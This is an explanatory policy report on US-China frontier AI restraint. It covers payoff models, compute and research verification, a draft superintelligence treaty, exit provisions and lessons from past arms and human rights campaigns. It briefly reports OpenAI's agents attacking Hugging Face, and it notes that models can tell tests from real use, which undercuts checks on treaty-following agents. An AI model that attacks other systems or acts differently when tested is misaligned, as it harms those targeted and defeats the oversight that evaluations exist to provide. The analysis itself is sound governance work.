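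China might refuse a deal even if it shared American fears. A freeze at today's level would leave it in second place, so its payoff from mutual restraint might be only 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 it would get from racing alone. Washington could improve the offer with advanced chips, but these would help China race if it later broke the agreement. Bessent said in November that the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

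### Companies and middle powers

AI companies have spent too much to welcome a long pause. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, cites an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by large data centre operators in 2026. It argues that companies have commercial reasons to resist limits on capability, transparency rules and verification. A government that stopped them from releasing new models would put at risk much of the revenue meant to repay that spending.

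Yet in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to Mint, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, backed slowing down just enough to stay ahead of Chinese AI. Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". Analysts at the data firm PitchBook thought it was a market strategy, since audits and complex rules would be hardest on smaller competitors. The executives may be sincere and still profit. But a slowdown that guarantees an American lead is the kind of deal that would be worth only 1.5 to China.

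Middle powers, which have some international influence but no leading AI industry, could increase the penalty for cheating. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The EU controls access to a rich market, and the Gulf states can offer cheap energy for data centres. If the United States alone could impose a penalty of 1, no detection rate would deter cheating. If the chip suppliers joined in and raised the penalty to 3, a detection rate above 33% would be enough. Energy gives less leverage, because the United States and China can generate their own.

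This leverage works much better against China than against the United States. The main chip suppliers depend on American technology or military protection and already help restrict Chinese access. They would find it much harder to cut off an American company, so Beijing would have little reason to think American cheating would have consequences. Many middle powers also want access to American chips and models, which Chatham House says has made them less interested in strict rules.

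### States that stay outside

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind the other 190 or so countries. Most of them could not train a frontier model, so they would benefit from a safer world without giving anything up. This free riding would do little harm beyond leaving others to pay for the inspectors.

A third state that could build such models, or attract companies that can, is a bigger problem. It would get 3 by joining, like the others, but might get 4 by staying out, because it would still benefit from the members' restraint and could also take the customers and engineers their companies had lost. Each outsider also makes restraint less worthwhile for the members. Suppose each one lowers a member's score for restraint by 0.4, while racing alone still gives it 2. With two outsiders, the members would get 2.2 and stay, but with three they would get 1.8 and do better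 to leave. The agreement could therefore collapse even if neither superpower had cheated.

Dasdan (2025) explains in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that as a group grows, each member's restraint does less good, but the temptation to defect stays the same. His paper also includes an index that rates advanced AI as many times harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were, though the ranking depends on the scores he chose and he presents the work as preliminary. Even with this difficulty, a ban on selling chips to outsiders would make joining the better choice in the example once it reduced an outsider's payoff by more than 1 point.

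### Would it take a crisis?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the talks of autumn 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that states will agree on serious limits before AI does serious damage. He thinks the United States needs little from other countries on AI, because it could regulate its own companies if it wanted to. The United States and China also guard their leading models as strategic secrets, which verification could expose. He says middle powers have no leverage, which seems too strong, since some of them make the chips AI depends on, but he is right that they fear losing American favour.

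He also argues that governments will keep changing their minds. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about product markets. Once AI became politically important, more senior politicians took over, reopened earlier compromises and nearly abandoned the law. Treaty negotiators could have the same trouble with more governments involved. They might spend two years on deepfakes and copyright, then find that their leaders now cared about cyberweapons or jobs.

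Leicht therefore expects narrow deals after something has gone wrong. The Washington Naval Treaty came in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford to keep building warships and the United States had little need for more. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with one danger from one country and had the support of China and Russia, though Leicht admits that it did not last. He advises experts to prepare short, separate proposals that leaders could adopt at a crisis summit, partly because hurried deals can be bad.

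Events since then have mostly matched Leicht's expectations. The United States and China announced their incident channel two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The channel is narrow and came from their leaders. But the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models shows more interest from middle powers than he expected.

The case for optimism is that enemies have cooperated when they feared the same disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. Within a year they set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they could not agree on inspections. Both the fear of disaster and the chance of detection affected what they were willing to sign, much as in the game. The example also supports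 Leicht, because these agreements came after a crisis, and an AI crisis might do damage that no later treaty could repair.

Roussel and colleagues think fear of AI is already rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. But most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office, and is more about researchers and the public than about the leaders who would have to sign an agreement.

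### What the model leaves out

The game has two players who choose once, but governments choose repeatedly, so a state that is cheated this year can retaliate next year. The threat of retaliation usually helps cooperation, but not if the race ends with one state so far ahead that retaliation no longer matters. Governments also have options between racing and stopping, such as building more powerful models with stricter tests, and these may be easier to agree on than a pause.

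Nobody knows how dangerous winning the race would be. The 20% in the example is invented, and the 15% used by Roussel and colleagues rests on the guesses of experts who disagree widely. A government may also misjudge how worried its rival is. If Washington and Beijing each privately feared winning but thought the other did not, both would race. Talks that revealed these fears could then be worth having, even if they produced no rules.

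Governments are also made up of people who want different things. In the United States, Cammack opposes slowing down, while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A president can make a promise that Congress will not fund or a successor will not keep, and voters can change what presidents and Congress want. A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that superintelligence might help an individual leader escape ageing, which could make winning matter far more to him than to the people he governs.

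## Could compliance with an AI treaty be checked?

Governments could probably check most of what happens in large, declared data centres, although some of the tools are unfinished. They could not reliably find small, hidden ones, which will matter more if developers keep learning to train capable models with less compute. Stricter inspections would help, but they would also expose information that the inspected state wants to protect.

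### Inspections reveal more than cheating

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons because of the conflict between checking and secrecy. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could more easily attack or overtake it. Sometimes no inspection can do both. They find this problem in the interwar rivalries, the Cold War and the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1991.

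In the scores for the race between two states, mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A penalty of 2 points deters cheating only if the chance of detection exceeds 50%. Suppose inspectors who stay outside a data centre catch 30% of cheats, which is too few, and the host loses 0.2 points because secrets leak. Inspectors who can read every file catch 90%, but the host loses 2.5 points. That leaves it with 0.5, so it would rather race and get 1. An inspection that catches 60% and takes 1 point from the host would work, because it would deter cheating and leave each state with 2 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether AI allows such a compromise.

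Inspectors at an AI data centre might learn a model's weights, a company's training methods or what the military uses its chips for. Even a list of data centres is sensitive, because a rival could use it to choose what to hack or bomb.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, until it was safe to continue.

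The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. Other states could join the treaty and perhaps later the council. The council could amend the treaty for every member. This avoids the usual problem of states following different versions, but gives smaller countries little reason to feel that the rules are theirs. A technical body would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, its head could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan could accept inspections of its chip factories under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

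The main limits would be:

- **Training:** Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who would check that the code used only approved methods. Further training of models that already existed could use at most 10^23 operations.
- **Chips:** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders.
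- **Research:** Members would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that helps people train models outside monitored facilities, or that produces better AI chips. Specialised work, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

The training ban would start at 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs extra safety measures and a hundredth of California's threshold. By mid-2025, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. They could keep running those models but could not train new ones on the same scale.

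If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about whether that right covers a threat that has not yet materialised. A nuclear power whose data centre had been bombed might also retaliate despite its promise.

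A more basic weakness is that a short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also veto a finding that it had broken the treaty. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but the other side would then have to rely on the spies and threats it already has.

The draft also faces the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. It would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive military and intelligence sites and rely more on automated monitoring there, yet those are obvious places to hide a secret project. Moving chips into fewer facilities would make them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage but a defence ministry might not.

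They accept that no government is ready to sign such a treaty and outline a gradual start. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and share information. Next they would set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems each year and give notice of large training runs. The two countries would then test inspection methods together while negotiating the limits. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither is publicly known to have promised notice of training runs.

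### Where detection fails first

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals and divides enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop people from misusing monitored chips, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

In the other two tasks, inspectors start out knowing where the chips are. If they cannot tell what a declared data centre is doing, they can have its power cut and check that it stays off. New chips depend on very few suppliers, including ASML, TSMC and the three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Governments could therefore track chips from the factory or, in the worst case, halt production.

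Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and usually looks distinctive from space, while a much smaller one resembles an ordinary commercial building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But Koopmanschap and Barten think even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government tried to hide it.

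Sales records can narrow the search. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large buildings.

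How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the compute cap. By the draft treaty's estimates, 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days, and satellites would probably not spot a facility of that size. Two of the other proposals set their cap at 10^27, which would take the same cluster 32 years to reach. A higher cap is therefore far easier to enforce, but it permits far more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

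The timetable also shows how difficult the smallest clusters are to deal with. The treaty text gives members 120 days to declare and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100s, but the appendix gives them until the second year to register clusters close to that size.

*How to Catch a GPU* covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or what would happen after someone found a violation. Either problem could cause the treaty to fail even if satellite monitoring worked.

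### How a fixed cap loses force

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations today, ten times the draft's cap of 10^24. After three years at that rate, it would take 10^25 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^23, which is below the cap and therefore legal. If efficiency improved sixfold each year instead, it would take 10^25 ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10^22.

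| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time this takes on 16 H100s | When the need falls below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 20 years | Never |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 years | After 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9 months | After 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 6.7 × 10^22 | 7 weeks | After 1.4 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 5 weeks | After 1.3 years |

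The training times on 16 H100s matter because the treaty would let anyone keep a cluster that small without declaring it. In the threefold case, a group could produce the dangerous model on such a cluster in nine months, though the training run would still legally need approval.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the threefold rate. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. The sixfold rate is just outside this range, so it is a pessimistic case, but the study covers language models only up to 2023, and progress may have sped up or slowed down since. The average also hides jumps. The transformer, the design that most language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal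 to roughly two years of progress. Some improvements help large and small models by different amounts, so a rate measured at one scale may be wrong at another.

If the council kept lowering the cap, it would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, many of which inspectors could not find, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore restricts research as well as compute. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain to 10%, the ability in the example would take about 24 years to come within the cap.

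### Checking what researchers do

Research is even harder to monitor than training. About half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Under the draft treaty, anyone could run such experiments without declaring the chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes clusters that inspectors are more likely to know about.

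Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, later published *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban, in four groups based on what they target.

| Target | Mechanisms | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers; interviews with researchers and officials; lie detection | That someone with inside knowledge has seen, or is hiding, a secret project |
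| | Intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; sting operations | Signs of secret hiring or chip rental, and people willing to take part |
| | International search warrants | Whether files and computers at a suspected site contain banned work |
| | Public orders from leaders to comply | No direct evidence, but staff may be more willing to refuse or report banned work |
| Declared organisations | AI review of computer code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; controlled workplaces | Whether staff at a known laboratory are doing banned research |
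| | Advance registration of research plans; review before publication; records on request | Whether the work matches what the laboratory declared |
| | Signed statements from several employees | That a cover-up would require several people to lie |
| | Training for researchers | No direct evidence, but fewer accidental breaches |
| | Monitoring of chip design software; monitoring of chip factories | Whether anyone is developing better AI chips |
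| | Tests of AI models | Unexplained gains in ability, which would justify an investigation |
| Declared chips | Review of training code; review of training data | Whether a training run uses new methods or improved data |
| | Monitoring of what people ask models to do; classification of chip activity | Whether models or chips are being used for banned research |
| | Limiting chips to approved models | That declared chips cannot run a model able to do the research |
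| Spread of tools and knowledge | Preventing AI that can do AI research; stopping its spread; protecting algorithms and data | No direct evidence, but fewer people would be able to cheat |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at exposing secret projects. Money can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would add asylum for informants and their families. This would be valuable, but an engineer in a secret military laboratory would have to get out of the country to use it.

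Scher prefers automated checks for known laboratories. A program could read all of a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it found banned research. This could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy, since no foreign official would see the code unless the program raised an alarm. The inspectors would still need proof that the company had submitted all its code and had not tricked the program.

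A research ban would also work partly by discouraging people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most companies and researchers do not want to break the law, though he calls the figure speculative. This deterrent effect may matter less as AI systems take over more of the research. A secret project that needed only chips and a copied model would have few employees who could talk to inspectors, and most measures aimed at people would stop working.

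A government could also use search warrants, interviews and monitoring software to persecute scientists it disliked, even if nobody violated the AI treaty. Scher warns that some of the 28 measures would need strong safeguards against this.

### What is ready now

Governments could start using some of these methods now. They already run whistleblower programmes, interview suspects and gather intelligence, and companies could easily collect signed statements from staff. Satellites can find most large data centres that aren't hidden. Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras and seals to watch declared sites. Switching chips off and checking that they stay off needs no new technology.

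Other tools exist in an early form or for another purpose. Programmers use AI to check code for bugs, and AI developers scan requests to their models for signs of misuse, but the results don't have to convince a suspicious foreign government. Cloud companies can detect customers who are secretly mining cryptocurrency, a simpler version of the problem of recognising banned AI experiments. Software updates could make some existing chips report their location, though a capable state could probably get around this.

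Researchers have proposed chips that could prove to a rival what they were doing, even if their owner tampered with them, but these remain only a proposal. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that good versions would take two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant progress since. Researchers have also suggested ways to prove which data a company used to train a model, but these need more work too. Reliably limiting chips to approved models is also an unsolved problem.

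A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on foreign inspectors inside data centres, which exposes the most secrets, or on switching off chips that inspectors could not check, which wastes expensive equipment. Better chips could reduce the need for both, which is a reason to fund research on them before anyone agrees to a treaty.

### How an agreement ends

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the provisions for ending treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties defines a point at which its purpose is fulfilled and the whole treaty lapses. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

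Several arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state decides for itself whether this has happened, and others may disagree. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that the treaty prevented defences against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members do not accept that its withdrawal was valid. Leaving out the exit clause makes withdrawal legally harder, because under the Vienna Convention a state generally cannot leave a treaty without one unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

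Notice periods for withdrawal vary from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. Finke recommends four months for an agreement that caps training compute. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so a member could respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up. He would drop the exit clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

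The draft by Scher and colleagues instead requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. The duty to give up the chips matters more than the length of the notice, because a country that kept 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's cap in less than three hours and reach 10^26 operations in 12 days. Yet a great power that left because it felt endangered would be unlikely to give up its most valuable computers first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but each country would have to trust the other not to use them during an unrelated dispute.

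An AI agreement also needs a way to end because it succeeded. Finke compares several possible tests:

- **A fixed date** is easy to check, but it says little about safety and gives companies time to prepare for a rush when the limits end.
- **Approval by experts** could track the danger more closely, but governments might not accept a council that can overrule them.
- **A period without AI accidents** is weak evidence, since the models that the agreement allows may be much safer than those it prevents. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.
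- **A joint international AI project** might reduce competition, but a country whose participation was essential could keep the agreement alive by refusing to join.

He proposes postponing the choice. The limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members then disagreed, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. This is a sensible way to start without settling every question, but training efficiency would keep improving in the meantime unless the agreement also restricted research. If it tripled each year, after five years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today.

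### AI agents that refuse to break treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different way for states to make their promises believable. Governments would build their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to obey instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. For example, if two countries agreed not to attack each other's power grids, their agents would refuse an official's order to break into the other country's grid. Neither side would then have to monitor every order the other gives, so the treaty might expose fewer secrets.

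This works only if the AI agent reliably understands the treaty, notices when a series of harmless-looking tasks adds up to a violation, and refuses even when its operator tries to trick it. It also must not exploit loopholes that the negotiators missed. The proposal is conditional on treaty-following agents being "technically and legally feasible". Because models can often distinguish tests from real use, a rival could not be sure that an agent that passed every test would also refuse a real order.

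The rival would also have to know that the government was using the treaty-following version. A state could show inspectors that version and run another one elsewhere, or give the job to human hackers. Scher describes proving which model a chip is running as an unsolved problem. The approach therefore replaces some inspections of a government's conduct with inspections of its software and chips.

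Treaty-following agents could be useful for rules about how governments use AI, such as limits on cyberattacks. They are much less suited to a ban on building more powerful systems, because people can train a model without an agent's help. Scher and colleagues want such a ban because they think developers cannot yet make AI agents behave reliably. If they are right, treaty-following agents would not be trustworthy enough to replace inspectors when the treaty was most needed.

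## How have organised publics shaped treaties and their enforcement in other fields?

Organised publics have helped bring about several arms treaties, but they have rarely persuaded a great power to give up a weapon it wanted to keep. They have also pressed governments to comply with treaties, mostly in countries where people could organise and had something to gain by doing so. An organised, or mobilised, public means people who act together on an issue by voting, campaigning, suing, striking, protesting or reporting wrongdoing, and not people who only hold an opinion about it.

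### Negotiating at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a national leader as sitting at two tables, one with foreign leaders and one at home with legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. Putnam calls the deals that would win enough support at home a government's win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

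Win-sets help explain why the 1963 test ban did not cover underground nuclear tests. In talks early that year, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept fewer than seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he had already struggled to get his ministers to accept three. A treaty that left out underground tests did not need inspections, so it was easier for both leaders to get approved at home.

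A campaign can widen a win-set by making it politically risky to reject a treaty. But Putnam points out that a wider win-set also makes it easier for the other side to press a negotiator for concessions. If American voters had been content with three inspections, a complete ban might have become possible, but on Soviet terms. Negotiators therefore like to say that they can't concede more because the treaty would be rejected at home. During the talks on the Panama Canal treaty, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the result. A public that wants a treaty on any terms deprives its own negotiators of this argument.

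Domestic opposition can also make a government break a promise it meant to keep. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from the deliberate cheating in a prisoner's dilemma. A foreign government therefore has to judge whether a leader can keep a promise as well as whether the leader is sincere. In the mid-1980s, West Germany hesitated to coordinate economic policy with the United States because it doubted that President Reagan could get a promised budget cut through Congress.

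Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic approval that a deal needs in practice, democratic or not. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. One-party states have win-sets too, though generals and party officials may set them.

Putnam's main example is the economic summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by an extra 1% of national output, and the United States agreed to stop controlling domestic oil prices. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy that foreign governments were demanding but were losing the argument at home, and foreign pressure helped them win. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public while letting himself be pushed into a policy he privately favoured. The people who mattered at Bonn were mostly officials, businesses and unions, so the case offers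 little evidence about mass protest. But it suggests that campaigners will do best when they have allies in government who need only a little more support.

### Four campaigns for arms treaties

The campaign against atmospheric nuclear tests grew after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In the United States, the chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures, and the group Women Strike for Peace held marches in dozens of cities. Researchers in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth and found that the teeth contained rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout.

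There is good evidence that campaigners against nuclear testing helped produce the 1963 treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave them most of the credit for moving the president towards it. When letters to Congress ran heavily against the treaty, Kennedy turned to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a founder of the anti-testing group SANE, to help build public support. The Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. Kennedy won over his generals by promising to continue these, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

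The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982, and that November voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states in 1984, and no freeze treaty followed.

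The nuclear freeze campaign and the larger protests in Western Europe may have contributed to the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Reagan had proposed eliminating them in November 1981, while Europeans were protesting against new American missiles due to be deployed in Europe, and some of his officials expected Moscow to refuse. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted six years later, Washington could hardly reject its own offer. Reagan's national security adviser Robert McFarlane also recalled that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to congressional funding for new weapons. However, Gorbachev's rise to power and Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons explain at least as much. The protesters also failed to keep out the American missiles, whose deployment gave Moscow a reason to bargain.

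The landmine campaign has the strongest claim to have produced a treaty. Six non-governmental organisations founded it in 1992, when many armies still treated anti-personnel mines as ordinary weapons. Official talks on mines required consensus, so any government could block a ban. In 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to negotiate separately and sign a ban within about a year. Campaigners helped plan the process and attended the talks. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, the other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty without the United States. So many governments probably would not have changed their policy so quickly without the campaign.

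The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. But many countries that did join had mines, and have destroyed tens of millions of them. States that fear invasion have been less willing to keep the ban. After Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine, five of them gave notice in 2025 that they would leave: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland.

Campaigners for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed the landmine model by stressing what the weapons do to people and working with governments that were willing to go ahead without the great powers. The treaty won 122 votes at the United Nations and took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. A citizens' petition and pressure from parliament led the Netherlands to attend the negotiations as the only NATO member there, but the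 Dutch government still cast the only vote against the treaty.

The great powers joined the test ban because it left them free to do most of what they wanted. Campaigners got stricter rules on landmines and nuclear weapons by going ahead without those powers. A ban on superintelligence backed by a hundred countries that have no leading AI developer would be closer to the nuclear weapons ban than to the landmine ban, because its members would have almost nothing to give up. It might still make work on superintelligence less respectable, but that is a much weaker effect than stopping it.

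### Why a government might keep its word

After a government signs a treaty, its reasons to comply depend partly on which domestic groups gain from compliance. Dai (2005), in *Why Comply?*, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a government's decision reflects these groups' electoral influence and how much they know.

In a simplified version, suppose 30% of voters would benefit if their government kept a pollution treaty, and 10% work in industries that would lose from it. If everyone votes on this issue and knows what the government is doing, the government should comply. But the losers will notice a new rule at once, because they pay for it, while the beneficiaries may not be able to tell whether the air is getting cleaner. If only a fifth of them can, 6% of voters will reward compliance and 10% will punish it, so the government would win more votes by breaking the treaty. A published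 monitoring report that informed half of the beneficiaries would raise the 6% to 15%, and complying would again win more votes. An international body could therefore improve compliance just by informing voters, without penalising anyone.

Elections can strengthen or weaken a government's compliance with a treaty. *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai, 2006) shows that the effect depends on which domestic groups gain and lose from compliance, and how much political influence each has. If the losers are more numerous or better organised, a democratic government has more reason to break the treaty than a government that can ignore them. *Democratic differences* (Rickard, 2010) finds that electoral competition helps explain why some democracies keep world trade rules better than others. For example, a government that needs votes in a few steel towns may be tempted to give them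 a subsidy that breaks those rules.

An AI treaty would face a severe form of this problem. The benefit of avoiding a disaster would be spread across the whole population, and nobody could point to a disaster that had not happened, while the companies that lost money would know exactly how much they had lost.

### The dispute over human rights treaties

Researchers have studied the public's role in compliance most closely in human rights. Foreign governments rarely lose anything when a state mistreats its own citizens, so they have little reason to punish it. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) contrasts this with trade, where a country that breaks the rules can expect its partners to retaliate. If human rights treaties have any effect, much of it probably comes from people inside the country.

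Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, found little sign that ratifying human rights treaties improves countries' practices. She compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But once she accounted for other influences, such as war, wealth and democracy, ratification often went with worse ratings than expected. She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices across all countries, though ratification did seem to go with better practices in full democracies.

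Hathaway suggests that ratifying a human rights treaty can take pressure off a government. The government can get credit for declaring its support, and with few monitors and little enforcement, there is little checking of whether it does anything else. She does not claim to have proved that treaties cause abuse. Governments with bad records may be more likely to ratify, or ratification may expose more of their violations. She also allows that treaties might help activists in the longer term.

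Simmons identifies three ways a treaty can change domestic politics. It can put a subject on the government's agenda, give people grounds to sue, and encourage them to organise. Whether they organise depends on how much they value the right the treaty protects and how likely they are to win it. She argues that researchers should not expect the same effect everywhere.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose organising takes 1 point of effort. In a stable autocracy, a right might be worth 10 points to people, but with a 2% chance of success the expected gain is only 0.2. In a stable democracy, they might have a 90% chance, but they already have most of their rights, so the treaty adds only 1 point and the expected gain is 0.9. In a country between the two, a right worth 8 points and a 50% chance of success give an expected gain of 4, making this the only case where the gain exceeds the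 effort.

Simmons tested the idea with case studies and statistics on several major treaties. Because governments that ratify may already intend to improve, she tried to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons for ratifying it. She found that treaties improved practices on average. For civil rights and torture, the effects were strongest in the many countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She expects weaker effects wherever a treaty threatens a government's hold on power. For example, a ruler can send more girls to school with little risk of losing office, but may believe that torture keeps the opposition quiet.

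In Japan, women's groups and a few members of parliament used the UN treaty on discrimination against women to press for a stronger employment law. In Israel, a small rights group cited the Convention Against Torture before the Supreme Court to challenge the use of "moderate physical pressure" in interrogations. The court ruled in 1999 that interrogators could not use such methods without express authority from parliament. In each country, the treaty made it harder for the government to do nothing, although the campaigners could not have forced it to act.

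Simmons later tested whether people care about treaties, in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2012). She asked students, academics and conference participants in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Half also read that a treaty their country had ratified banned such abuse. This raised the share answering yes from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia. These respondents knew more about international affairs than most voters, and answering a survey is much easier than joining a campaign.

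She and a colleague also looked for the rewards that repressive governments supposedly get for signing, but found no increase in aid, trade or foreign investment that they could link to ratification. In 3,625 daily press briefings, the US State Department never praised a country for ratifying a human rights treaty. These findings weaken both Hathaway's explanation and Poirier and Hoffman's suggestion that such governments sign for diplomatic rewards, although governments might still sign because they wrongly expect a reward.

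### Why the results differ

Hathaway found the best results in full democracies, but Simmons found the weakest effects in stable democracies. They used different data and methods, and later research has not settled the disagreement. *Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) concludes that human rights law works best in stable or emerging democracies and in countries with strong civil society, meaning active groups independent of the state, but may fail among the worst abusers. *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* (Neumayer, 2005) finds that ratification rarely helps by itself, and that improvement is more likely in countries that are more democratic or have more links to international non-governmental organisations.

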